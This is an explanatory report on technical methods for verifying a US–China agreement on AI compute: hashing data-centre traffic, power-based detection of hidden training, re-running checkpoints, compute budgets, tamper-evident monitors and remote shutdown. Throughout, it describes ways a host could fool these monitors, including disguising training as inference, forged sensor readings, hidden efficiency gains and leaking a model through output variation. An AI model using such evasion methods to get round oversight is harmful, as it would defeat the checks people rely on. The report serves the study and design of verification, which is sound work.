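A simpler approach is to record only what enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes hashes of all this traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector keeps the hashes while the host keeps the data. The inspector then picks hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secured facility, which checks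 whether the declared model would have produced it.

This needs few checks, however much traffic there is. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200). An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector, so the host can confirm that only hashes leave. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

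Their design makes it hard to send the result of a hidden training run out through the monitored cables, but it doesn't stop the run itself. It also depends on guards and cameras to keep anyone from adding another connection or carrying out a drive. A state could still use the hidden model inside the building without sending it anywhere.

Scher and Thiergart would restrict the traffic instead of recording it. They suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text a finished model produces, but not the much larger updates of a training run. The inspector would need no access to the host's code, and the equipment requires only minor changes to existing technology. A group could still train a model by itself, doing about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. That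 is a small fraction of 10^26, but some proposed limits are lower.

### Measuring power and other physical signals

A sensor on a chip's power supply can show what kind of work the chip is doing without reading any of its data. During training, the chip updates the model's weights, which it doesn't do when running a finished model. These updates produce a recognisable pattern in the current the chip draws.

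In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A classifier then separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen.

The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on the other disguises detected at least 99 per cent of the disguised training. For the fourth, it detected only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

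Inspectors can't collect examples of every disguise a host might invent, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) builds its detector only from examples of permitted work, which in the experiment was idling and inference. The detector flags anything else. Over a test day on one H200, it found all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

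That result is excellent for one chip but would be a nuisance in a data centre, where 10,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them at once, which a large hidden run should cause. None of these experiments tested that, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models.

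The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a contaminated recording could make the detector miss hidden training, and that testing the detector with known training didn't always expose the fault. The inspector would therefore need to control what the chips ran during the recording. Many data centres will also declare some training. The detector would then have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, a much finer distinction than that between training and inference.

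Chips also have built-in sensors, which are cheaper to use than a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that a classifier using these sensors' readings averaged 95.2 per cent accuracy when the host used a disguise that wasn't in the classifier's training data. But the host's software reports the readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could forge them or replay old ones. Built-in sensors are therefore useful for monitoring a cooperative company, but a suspicious government would want its own probe.

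The host also has reason to distrust the probe. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct parts of AI models, so a sensor meant for verification could be used for spying. A slower sensor might be a good compromise. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, and the coarser readings would probably reveal less about the model. The raw readings could also stay inside a machine that both sides had secured.

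### Re-running declared work in a secured facility

Baker and colleagues call such a shared facility a trusted cluster. The inspector would supply, guard and operate its computers to be sure they ran the tests correctly. The host would control the room around them, block wireless signals, search the operators as they left, and let only the agreed results out. Both sides would still have to trust the hardware inside, which is why Scher and Thiergart call such facilities "a tall order".

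The facility could check whether a declared model has a forbidden capability and whether the host trained it as claimed. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors verify compliance with rules on large training runs by repeating parts of those runs. This takes far less computing than repeating everything, and the host can't cheat only in the parts it expects nobody to check.

*SciCheck* (2026) uses a version of this method to verify training in scientific research. The check, adapted to an agreement between governments, would have five steps.

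1. The host divides the training run into short segments. For each one, it saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and everything else needed to resume training, and records which data it used and the weights at the end.
2. The host combines these records into a single hash and gives it to the inspector. This is a commitment, because the host can't change any record afterwards without changing the hash.
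3. The inspector picks segments at random, using a number that nobody could have known before the commitment.
4. The host brings the records for those segments to the secured facility. Its machines confirm that they match the hash, start from the saved checkpoint and repeat the training.
5. The machines compare the weights they get with the weights the host recorded.

The two sets of weights will rarely match exactly, because chips can differ slightly in how they round numbers and in what order they add them. *SciCheck* therefore measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

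relative error = distance from recorded end to repeated end ÷ distance from start to recorded end

If the result is 0.01, the repeat ended very close to the recorded weights. A result near 1 means the mismatch is as large as all the progress the host claimed. The inspector has to set a limit between these values. If it is too strict, honest hosts will fail because of rounding, and if it is too loose, false records will pass. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments, honest variation looked small compared with the signs of cheating.

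The amount of computation the inspector must repeat depends mostly on the length of the segments. Suppose a run takes 90 days on 10,000 chips, and the host saves a checkpoint every hour, which makes 2,160 segments. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, repeating 60 segments chosen at random gives the inspector about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one. That takes 600,000 chip-hours, or 2.8 per cent of the original run, and would take a facility with 500 similar chips 50 days. If only 1 per cent are false, the inspector needs to repeat about 300 segments for the same chance, which would take that facility 250 days.

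One-minute segments would reduce those 250 days to about four, but the host would need to save 60 times as many checkpoints, each containing the entire model. To save space, *SciCheck* has the host commit at the end of each pass through the training data, after which the host can delete the segments that nobody picked. Developers train large language models on much of their data only once, so they would need to commit more often, perhaps every day.

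A deeper weakness of re-running is that a dishonest host might construct records that pass the comparison without having done the declared training. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the host to start from random weights and use its data in a random order, and having the inspector test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data just used to train it. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. A random order is also incompatible with a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new data as it learns.

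Declared inference can be checked in a similar way, by rerunning a random sample of users' requests. The host would have to store those requests, so the check would affect its customers' privacy as well as its own secrets.

### A compute budget for 10,000 chips

A host could pass every re-run and still use the same chips for a job it never declared. To rule this out, the inspector compares the work the chips could have done with the work the host declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

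Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The host declares 2.0 × 10^25 operations for a training run, 0.6 × 10^25 for inference and 0.2 × 10^25 for experiments. Re-runs support all three claims. The declared work adds up to 2.8 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 0.3 × 10^25 unexplained, or about 10 per cent of the chips' time. Some chips may have been broken or waiting for work. Power meters could confirm this, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

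The speed the chips reach in practice is harder to check. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of the peak, depending on the hardware, the type of work and how well engineers have written the program. Suppose the host declares the full 3.1 × 10^25 operations, so nothing appears to be missing, but its engineers have secretly raised the speed from 40 to 50 per cent of the peak. The chips can then finish the declared work in 72 days and spend the other 18 on a hidden job of 7.8 × 10^24 operations.

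The inspector could assume 50 per cent to be safe, but an honest host that gets 40 per cent could then account for only 72 of the 90 days and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such hosts make their programs more efficient, though this would give a rival useful technical knowledge. They also suggest combining the budget with physical sensors, because a program that had become much faster might draw current in a different pattern.

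An inspector could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. But training programs often calculate some results twice because that is quicker than storing them. An honest host's chips would then perform more operations than the declared job needs, and the inspector would have to know how many were repeats.

The size of the job that a host could hide depends on the error that remains.

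| Error in the inspector's total | Largest hidden job in 90 days | Number of chips it would occupy full time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.8 × 10^24 operations | 2,500 |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^24 operations | 1,000 |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^23 operations | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10^22 operations | 10 |

Whether an error of 10 per cent matters depends on the agreement. If the limit is 10^26 operations, a government hiding a forbidden run within this data centre's error would need almost eight years to complete it. It could finish in 90 days by connecting 33 such data centres and hiding an equally large job in each, but that would require a much bigger conspiracy.

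Compute accounting suits high limits much better than low ones, and limits will fall as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23. An error of 1 per cent in the inspector's estimate of the data centre's total would leave room for a job three times as large as the second limit. To rule out any job above that limit, the inspector would need to know the total to within about 0.3 per cent, and it's hard to see how power meters and estimates of efficiency could achieve that.

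Military work makes the budget harder to complete. A government might run weapons simulations on the same chips and refuse to let anyone rerun even a sample of them. Baker and colleagues suggest moving work unrelated to AI to ordinary processors, which would take it out of the budget. A secret military AI model would still need accelerators, and the inspector would have to test it under the same protections as a commercial model or leave the chips it uses unverified.

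### Evidence from staff and intelligence

People who work at the data centre may know about a hidden job that is too small for the budget to reveal. Large AI projects involve many such people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and both figures probably leave out some of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

A whistleblower programme has to let employees speak without their employer finding out who spoke. Baker and colleagues propose that the host regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspector has secured. If all of them go, a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informant. Employees could look at parts of the host's declaration there and point out anything that contradicts what they know. Both governments would agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose, to protect trade secrets. An agreement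 could also offer whistleblowers money and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

Interviews can be useful even when no one is willing to report a violation. An inspector could ask several engineers separately what share of its peak speed the cluster reaches, which is the most uncertain number in the compute budget. Engineers who had agreed to lie would all need to give the same false figure and keep their other answers consistent with it.

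Both methods are ready to use, but a determined government could restrict the hidden job to a few loyal people and watch them closely. It may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Inspectors could then use national intelligence, such as an informant's report or an intercepted message, to decide which of a hundred data centres to examine first.

### Nvidia and Chinese chips

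Attestation depends most on the chip's maker. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British company Graphcore had all implemented or announced some form of Confidential Computing by 2025, so the approach isn't unique to American chips. Inspectors would still have to examine each version separately. The built-in readings that Rahman and Tajdari used come through Nvidia's monitoring software, so a check on Ascend chips would need an equivalent from Huawei.

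Taps at the edge of a data centre, interviews and intelligence work the same way whatever chips are inside. Taps deeper inside would have to fit each maker's connections. Compute accounting works for any chip in principle, but the inspector needs to know the chip's true peak speed. If a maker working with its government understated the speed by 20 per cent, every compute budget for that chip would leave room for a large hidden job. To check the speed, inspectors could test sample chips against ones they know, or take a few apart and examine the circuits.

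Re-running work is harder with a rival's chips, because the inspector wants to repeat the work on machines it trusts. If translating the program for those machines changed the results too much, the inspector could simulate the host's chip on other computers. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation, which would limit it to very small samples. Without simulation, the secured facility would need some of the host's own chips, and the inspector would have to guard against backdoors in them.

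Probes that measure electrical current should work on any accelerator, since all accelerators draw power. Kimpson's approach suits Chinese chips particularly well because the inspector makes the reference recordings on the host's hardware and doesn't need to own any Ascends. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether methods that don't depend on the chip's design can cover every case. Both probe experiments used an H200. Repeating them on an Ascend would be an obvious next step, but an American laboratory might need its government's permission because the US has warned against using these chips.

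## Building inspection equipment that both sides can trust

Power probes, network taps and secured computers can check declared work only if both governments trust the equipment. Suppose the United States and China agree to put monitors in a Chinese data centre. The American inspector must be sure that the Chinese host hasn't altered the monitors to report permitted work while the chips train a forbidden model. The host must be sure that the monitors don't copy its secrets or let the United States shut down the chips. Chinese inspectors and American hosts would have the same concerns in an American data centre.

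### Why neither side can build the monitor alone

A monitor that one side designs and makes by itself will satisfy only that side.

| Maker of the monitor | Inspector's confidence in its reports | Host's confidence that it doesn't spy or interfere |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector | High at first, lower after months in the host's building | Low |
| The host | Low | High |

Letting each side examine the finished monitor creates new doubts. If American engineers build the monitor and Chinese engineers take it apart before installing it, the Americans can't tell whether it was altered. If the Americans take it home a year later to check, it may contain a year of recordings from a Chinese data centre. Assurances from the maker don't help either, as Nvidia found when it denied that its H20 chip contained a backdoor.

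### How nuclear inspectors handled the same conflict

In nuclear verification, the inspector has to establish that the equipment works as designed and gives accurate readings, which researchers call authentication. The host has to establish that the equipment is safe and doesn't reveal secrets, which they call certification.

The two conflict because radiation detectors collect too much information. A detector can show that a sealed container holds plutonium, but its detailed readings also give clues to a warhead's design. In the 1989 Black Sea experiments, covered by the British Pugwash Group (2012), American and Soviet scientists took readings from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser. Routine inspections could hardly allow such readings. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2010), a meeting of the parties to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, explains that unrestricted access to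 warheads would breach the treaty and expose national secrets.

The researchers' solution was the information barrier. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* describes its simplest form, which compares the detector's data with criteria set in advance and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail", never the readings. But a barrier rigged to always show "pass" would look the same as a genuine one, so the inspector still has to authenticate it.

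The United States and Russia worked on this problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to verify plutonium from weapons programmes without learning anything that would help someone build a bomb. The project produced a workable method and a draft agreement before political changes in both countries ended it. Scientists kept working on the equipment, and in 2009, 13 years after the project began, they demonstrated a prototype that measured neutrons and gamma rays behind an information barrier.

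Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and testing on real warhead parts risked revealing secrets to it, so the two countries used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test a monitor on a small cluster running a publicly released model, which would let them look for faults without putting either side's secrets at risk.

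Even close allies disagreed about who should control the equipment. In an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, one team played the host and another the inspectors. The inspectors didn't expect to have to explain why they wanted to run certain authentication tests or reject certain equipment, while the host expected an equal say in authentication. This caused confusion and friction, according to a review by Los Alamos scientists summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The host had good reason to want a say, because a tool that can test a device can often alter it too. The US Department of Energy (2017) describes 15 years of such work with Britain as a basis for developing advanced equipment, and much of that development evidently still lay ahead.

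Duplicate equipment can reduce the conflict. The makers produce many identical units, and before any of them goes near a warhead, the inspector picks some at random to take home and dismantle. The rest are used at the host's site and never leave it. The inspector learns about the units in use from the ones it took apart, and the host loses no secrets.

These precedents are experiments and prototypes. No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier on warheads, and by April 2026 the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia had expired without a replacement, according to VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

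### Why chips are harder than warheads

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, whereas the world has more than 20 million frontier AI chips. Inspectors can bring warheads to a single detector one at a time, but AI chips run around the clock in thousands of buildings, so checking them requires many monitors that run continuously.

Chip designs also change much faster than warhead designs, which can stay in service for decades. Nvidia has gone from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin in about four years. If the two governments took 13 years to develop a monitor for one generation, the chips would be obsolete long before it was ready.

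The greatest difficulty is checking what happens inside the chip. An information barrier for warhead inspections answers a simple physical question, so its designers can use slow, simple electronics that an expert can check thoroughly. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, far too many to examine one by one. Unlike the plutonium in a warhead, the chip can also behave differently within seconds if the operator changes its software.

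The best response is probably to rely on a smaller device beside the accelerator rather than try to make the accelerator itself trustworthy. The separate device could be much simpler, and the same design could monitor several generations of chips from both countries.

### Designing and making it together

The first step would be to publish the monitor's design so that experts in both countries could search it for backdoors. Some security chip projects, such as OpenTitan, are already open. But a published design can still contain a weakness that looks like an ordinary engineering choice. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers that many people suspect the National Security Agency deliberately weakened. They suggest that states suspicious of each other design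 the device together from scratch and justify every choice to each other. Joint design would be most valuable for the physical defences, because experts have better methods for proving software correct than for proving that nobody can get through a seal.

A sound design doesn't help if the factory makes something else. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before fabrication can still be undetected when the chip is in use.

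Aarne and Petrie would therefore have both blocs oversee production, with staff from each on site. The factory's machines could make any other design only with an international representative's permission. Every processor would go to a randomly chosen independent laboratory for testing. Customers would also receive devices at random, so that a saboteur who made a bad batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

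The location of the factory would be a political problem. China would worry about a plant in Taiwan that depends on American tools, and the United States would worry about one run by SMIC. But a monitor needs much less computing power than an accelerator, so each country could probably make one on older production lines, whose larger circuits are also easier to examine. This would work better for a power sensor than for a device that processes all of a cluster's network traffic.

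Inspectors would then have to confirm that a finished chip matches the published design. Laboratories can scan a chip's layers, but matching the scanned layout to the code that describes the chip's logic is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented method that compares three-dimensional images constructed from the design with images constructed from measurements in the factory. This method could reveal an extra circuit, as long as nobody had tampered with the measurements.

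A factory can insert a Trojan without adding a circuit, by altering the dopants (the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves) and leaving the visible wiring unchanged. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) compares the available countermeasures and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends that neutral organisations carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

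Another option is to build the monitor from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their uniform structure may make physical oddities easier to spot. The factory also doesn't know which part of the chip will do which job, so it's hard to place a Trojan where it will be useful.

### Examining devices chosen at random

The most thorough examinations destroy the device, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose the factory delivers 1,000 monitors and someone has altered 10 of them. The inspector picks 100 at random and takes them apart. Each altered monitor has a 90 per cent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all 10 escape is about 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

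chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the inspector examines 300, each altered monitor has a 70 per cent chance of being missed, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7^10). The host can take its own random sample to look for spying functions. Both sides should contribute to the random choice, since a party that could predict the sample would keep the altered monitors out of it.

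If each monitor watched 10 chips, 10 altered monitors would hide the work of 100 chips. Someone planning a large secret training run would need to alter many more monitors and would be easier to catch. Aarne and Petrie calculate that examining 1 device in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices.

Sampling is much weaker against an attacker who needs only one device. According to Aarne and Petrie, smuggling a powerful model out of a monitored system might require compromising just one device. Examining a tenth of the devices would then catch the attacker only 10 per cent of the time. The host has the same problem if a single spying monitor could copy its best model.

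All of these figures assume that the examiner recognises an altered device on seeing it. Suppose the alteration is so subtle that a laboratory notices it in only 1 out of 10 altered monitors. Examining 300 monitors then gives a 26 per cent chance of finding anything, instead of 97 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.1)^10 ≈ 26%

Even taking apart all 1,000 monitors would give only a 65 per cent chance of finding an altered one, no better than a perfect examination of 100, and would leave none to install. If the laboratory can't recognise the alteration at all, the chance is zero whatever the sample size.

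A flaw in the shared design would be in all 1,000 monitors, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it. Sampling can catch changes made to some of the devices after the two sides have agreed on a design, but finding a flaw in the design requires reviewing the design itself.

Sampling is another reason to keep monitors separate from the accelerator. If the checking function were part of the chip, inspectors examining 10% of one million accelerators, at $30,000 each, would destroy $3 billion worth of them.

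### Devices that check each other

If the two sides can't agree on a common design, each could supply its own processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a pair of processors that follow the same specification, receive the same data and must produce identical outputs. If the American processor had a hidden instruction to leak secrets, its output would differ from the Chinese one's. The same would happen if the Chinese processor falsely reported compliance. Other countries could also trust the result, unless they thought the United States and China were colluding.

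Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. It could sit inside several nested enclosures, with each side making at least one. Alternatively, each side could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be as hard to open as possible. Doubling the security parts might raise their share of the whole system's cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

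If two processors disagree, an inspector can't tell which one is wrong. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using three and following the majority. For the United States and China, the third would have to come from a neutral maker, because a bloc that supplied two could always outvote the other. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker who compromised one processor could disrupt the accelerator by making that processor disagree. The attack would do much less damage if a mismatch alerted the inspector instead of stopping the chips.

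Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for recording hashes of a data centre's traffic. Each side watches the other's components through optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, so the device needs no processor that both sides trust. For outgoing traffic, it works roughly as follows.

1. Each side's random number generator commits to a number and then reveals it. The device combines the two numbers, so the result is unpredictable as long as one side was honest.
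2. A component uses these random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where the host could hide a message, such as connection numbers. It also sends the data on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.
3. The inspector's processor computes the hashes.
4. A component under the host's control sends the hashes to the inspector on its own schedule, so that the inspector's processor can't signal secrets through their timing. A splitter gives the host a copy to check.
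5. Another splitter lets the inspector confirm that the host's component hasn't changed the hashes.

The device works with any maker's accelerators, but it can't block every hidden message. A language model's answers vary slightly for innocent reasons, and the host could hide messages in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That is a worst case, and making the model's answers exactly reproducible would greatly reduce the leak.

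Nobody had tested the complete device in hardware when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned traffic in a similar way at full speed using commercial network switches, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

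### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

The most detailed design for a monitor beside the accelerator is in three linked reports from April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes an accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor. It would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and sign a short statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. The inspector would receive the statement but not the model or the exact number of operations.

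Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the **guarantee processor** is the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the cluster. Engineers can replace this part without redesigning the accelerator, and Amazon already puts its own version into Nvidia systems. The guarantee processor could treat the accelerator as a black box, so in principle the same design would work with an H200 or an Ascend. It could also repeat a small random sample of the accelerator's calculations to check whether the results match, ideally using about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip.

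Building the processor into the accelerator would make the processor harder to bypass. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that such accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the existing ones in frontier AI development, and the project would need substantial help from the chipmakers.

To count the operations in a large training run, the guarantee processors must work together. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If B sent back only a running total of 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Each processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed and sends the whole list along with the data. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

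A host might try to get around the count by taking a half-trained model out and bringing it back as new data. To prevent this, the processor would record a hash of all incoming data. The host could use the data only after an auditor confirmed where it came from, or after a wait of perhaps months.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also reacts. In one tamper-responsive design, a fine wire mesh runs through the walls and sensors measure its electrical properties. If a drill cuts the mesh, the readings change and the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements. It could also destroy the accelerator with a voltage surge. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could open a large number of them unnoticed.

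Ordinary security chips have used such enclosures for decades, but accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. One Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts. With air cooling, the air would have to flow through something like a metal-coated foam that left no straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, the coolant would have to pass its heat to a second liquid at the enclosure wall.

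Repairs are another difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Meta's records of a large training run that an accelerator has an unexpected hardware failure about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a sealed box with one chip would fail about every six years, but a sealed rack of 72 would have a failure about once a month. The operator could install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside, or inspectors could supervise each repair. Single-chip boxes would avoid most of this difficulty, but they would have to fit each type of accelerator closely and would take longer to design.

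Only four devices held the highest US government rating for this kind of physical security in April 2025, and an older device from one of their makers had been broken. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they don't know the cost per device. If the cost were $100,000, breaking into 10,000 enclosures would cost $1 billion, which might deter a government planning a secret training run, but breaking into one to steal a model would be cheap.

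The guarantee processor needs new software when engineers find flaws or the governments change the rules. It would accept an update only if a set number of parties on an approved list had signed it. If the list contained only the United States and China and the processor required both signatures, neither could secretly change the rules, but either could block an urgent repair. A longer list with a majority rule would stop any one party from blocking an update, but one of the two governments could be outvoted. Minor changes could require fewer signatures than major ones, and an update could also change the list.

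If the processor were used only for measurement, the operator could decide when to install an update, because each signed statement would specify which rules the processor had applied. The inspector could reject statements based on old rules.

**What does not exist yet.** By April 2025 there was a prototype that made detailed power measurements, but Petrie and Aarne describe most of the system as future work and divide it into four projects:

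- a tamper-evident enclosure for data-centre accelerators
- a guarantee processor that outsiders can examine
- a reliable record of the operations that many accelerators perform together
- software that decides from this record whether the work follows the rules.

Their estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million, not counting the work of combining the parts. That is cheap compared with a large data centre. Time is a bigger constraint. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they expect deployment to take two to four years even if the parts fit easily into existing systems.

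That date now looks unrealistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* gives late 2026 as the expected publication date for the first design profile for such hardware, with support for working demonstrations to come later. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in November 2024. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Cameras and seals could be useful while engineers work on the rest, if the host lets inspectors into the building.

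### Remote shutdown

Everything described so far could work without giving anyone the power to stop an accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats that power as an optional addition. With this addition, an accelerator would need a new licence periodically, perhaps every three months, and would stop working without one. The licence could arrive on a storage device, so the data centre wouldn't need an internet connection.

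*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more deeply embedded version, with many small security blocks throughout the accelerator. Each block would check that a licence was authentic and that the operator wasn't reusing an old one. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to disable the others. The host would have just as much trouble removing the blocks if it believed that its rival controlled the licences.

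Shutdown has advantages over measurement. If a monitor reports a forbidden training run, the inspecting government still has to persuade or threaten the host to stop it. An expired licence would stop the run without negotiation. The first of the three reports argues that shutdown would help against terrorists who don't care about punishment and powerful states that can withstand it.

Whoever can withhold a licence can shut down the chips, even if the device has no conventional kill switch. The report says the enclosure's self-destruct mechanism should be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An expired licence is less drastic than self-destruction, because the chips would work again after renewal, but a data centre that runs hospitals or an army's logistics could not wait.

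Requiring more signatures makes this worse, although it makes updates safer. Suppose the United States, China and three other states hold the signing keys.

| Signatures required | States needed to change the rules | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If only the two governments hold keys, neither possible signature requirement works well. Requiring both signatures lets each government shut down the other's data centres by not signing. If one signature is enough, each can license its own chips, and the mechanism enforces nothing. Licences and updates could have different signature requirements, but that wouldn't solve the problem for licences. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. This would suit a shutdown order better than a licence that expires by itself, because an order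 has no effect unless enough parties sign it. However, an operator could try to keep the order from reaching the chips.

Beijing suspected that the H20 chip contained a kill switch, though no evidence had been published. If an agreement openly installed one, Beijing would know it was there, and American generals would be just as unhappy to give China a veto over data centres in Texas. In a crisis, each government might fear that the other would refuse renewals first. A cautious government would therefore keep some accelerators outside the system, and inspectors most need to find those hidden chips.

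In either country, a shutdown would also mainly delay a determined government. The first report concedes that a state able to manufacture chips could gradually leave an agreement by making new ones without the device. The United States can already get such chips in large numbers, and China makes more of them each year. The delay would shrink as a country's own production grew.

A device that only measures does much less harm when it fails than one that can also shut chips down. If a monitor breaks or someone steals its key, the inspector loses information and can ask for a visit, but the host's chips keep running. The devices should therefore be physically unable to stop an accelerator, and the design review should confirm that they are. If an inspection found a violation, the operator could cut the power while inspectors watched, and a refusal to do so would be as clear a signal as the violation.

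## Choosing a first agreement that could be checked

Inspection equipment is useful only if both governments agree to let it into their data centres. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and their governments agreed to keep talking about its risks. None of the AI commitments they have announced concerns chips or verification.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

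The talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York on AI and trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said the next day that Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents.

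Before meeting Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House nevertheless announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. Both governments announced the channel on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

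On 10 November, Bessent described a wider agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Companies could follow the same testing practices without either government learning how many chips the other had.

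Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, and the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's account in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). AI chips did not come up in China's readout or in Trump's opening remarks, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, although Washington had issued its rule on chip rentals three days earlier. The White House had not yet released its readout.

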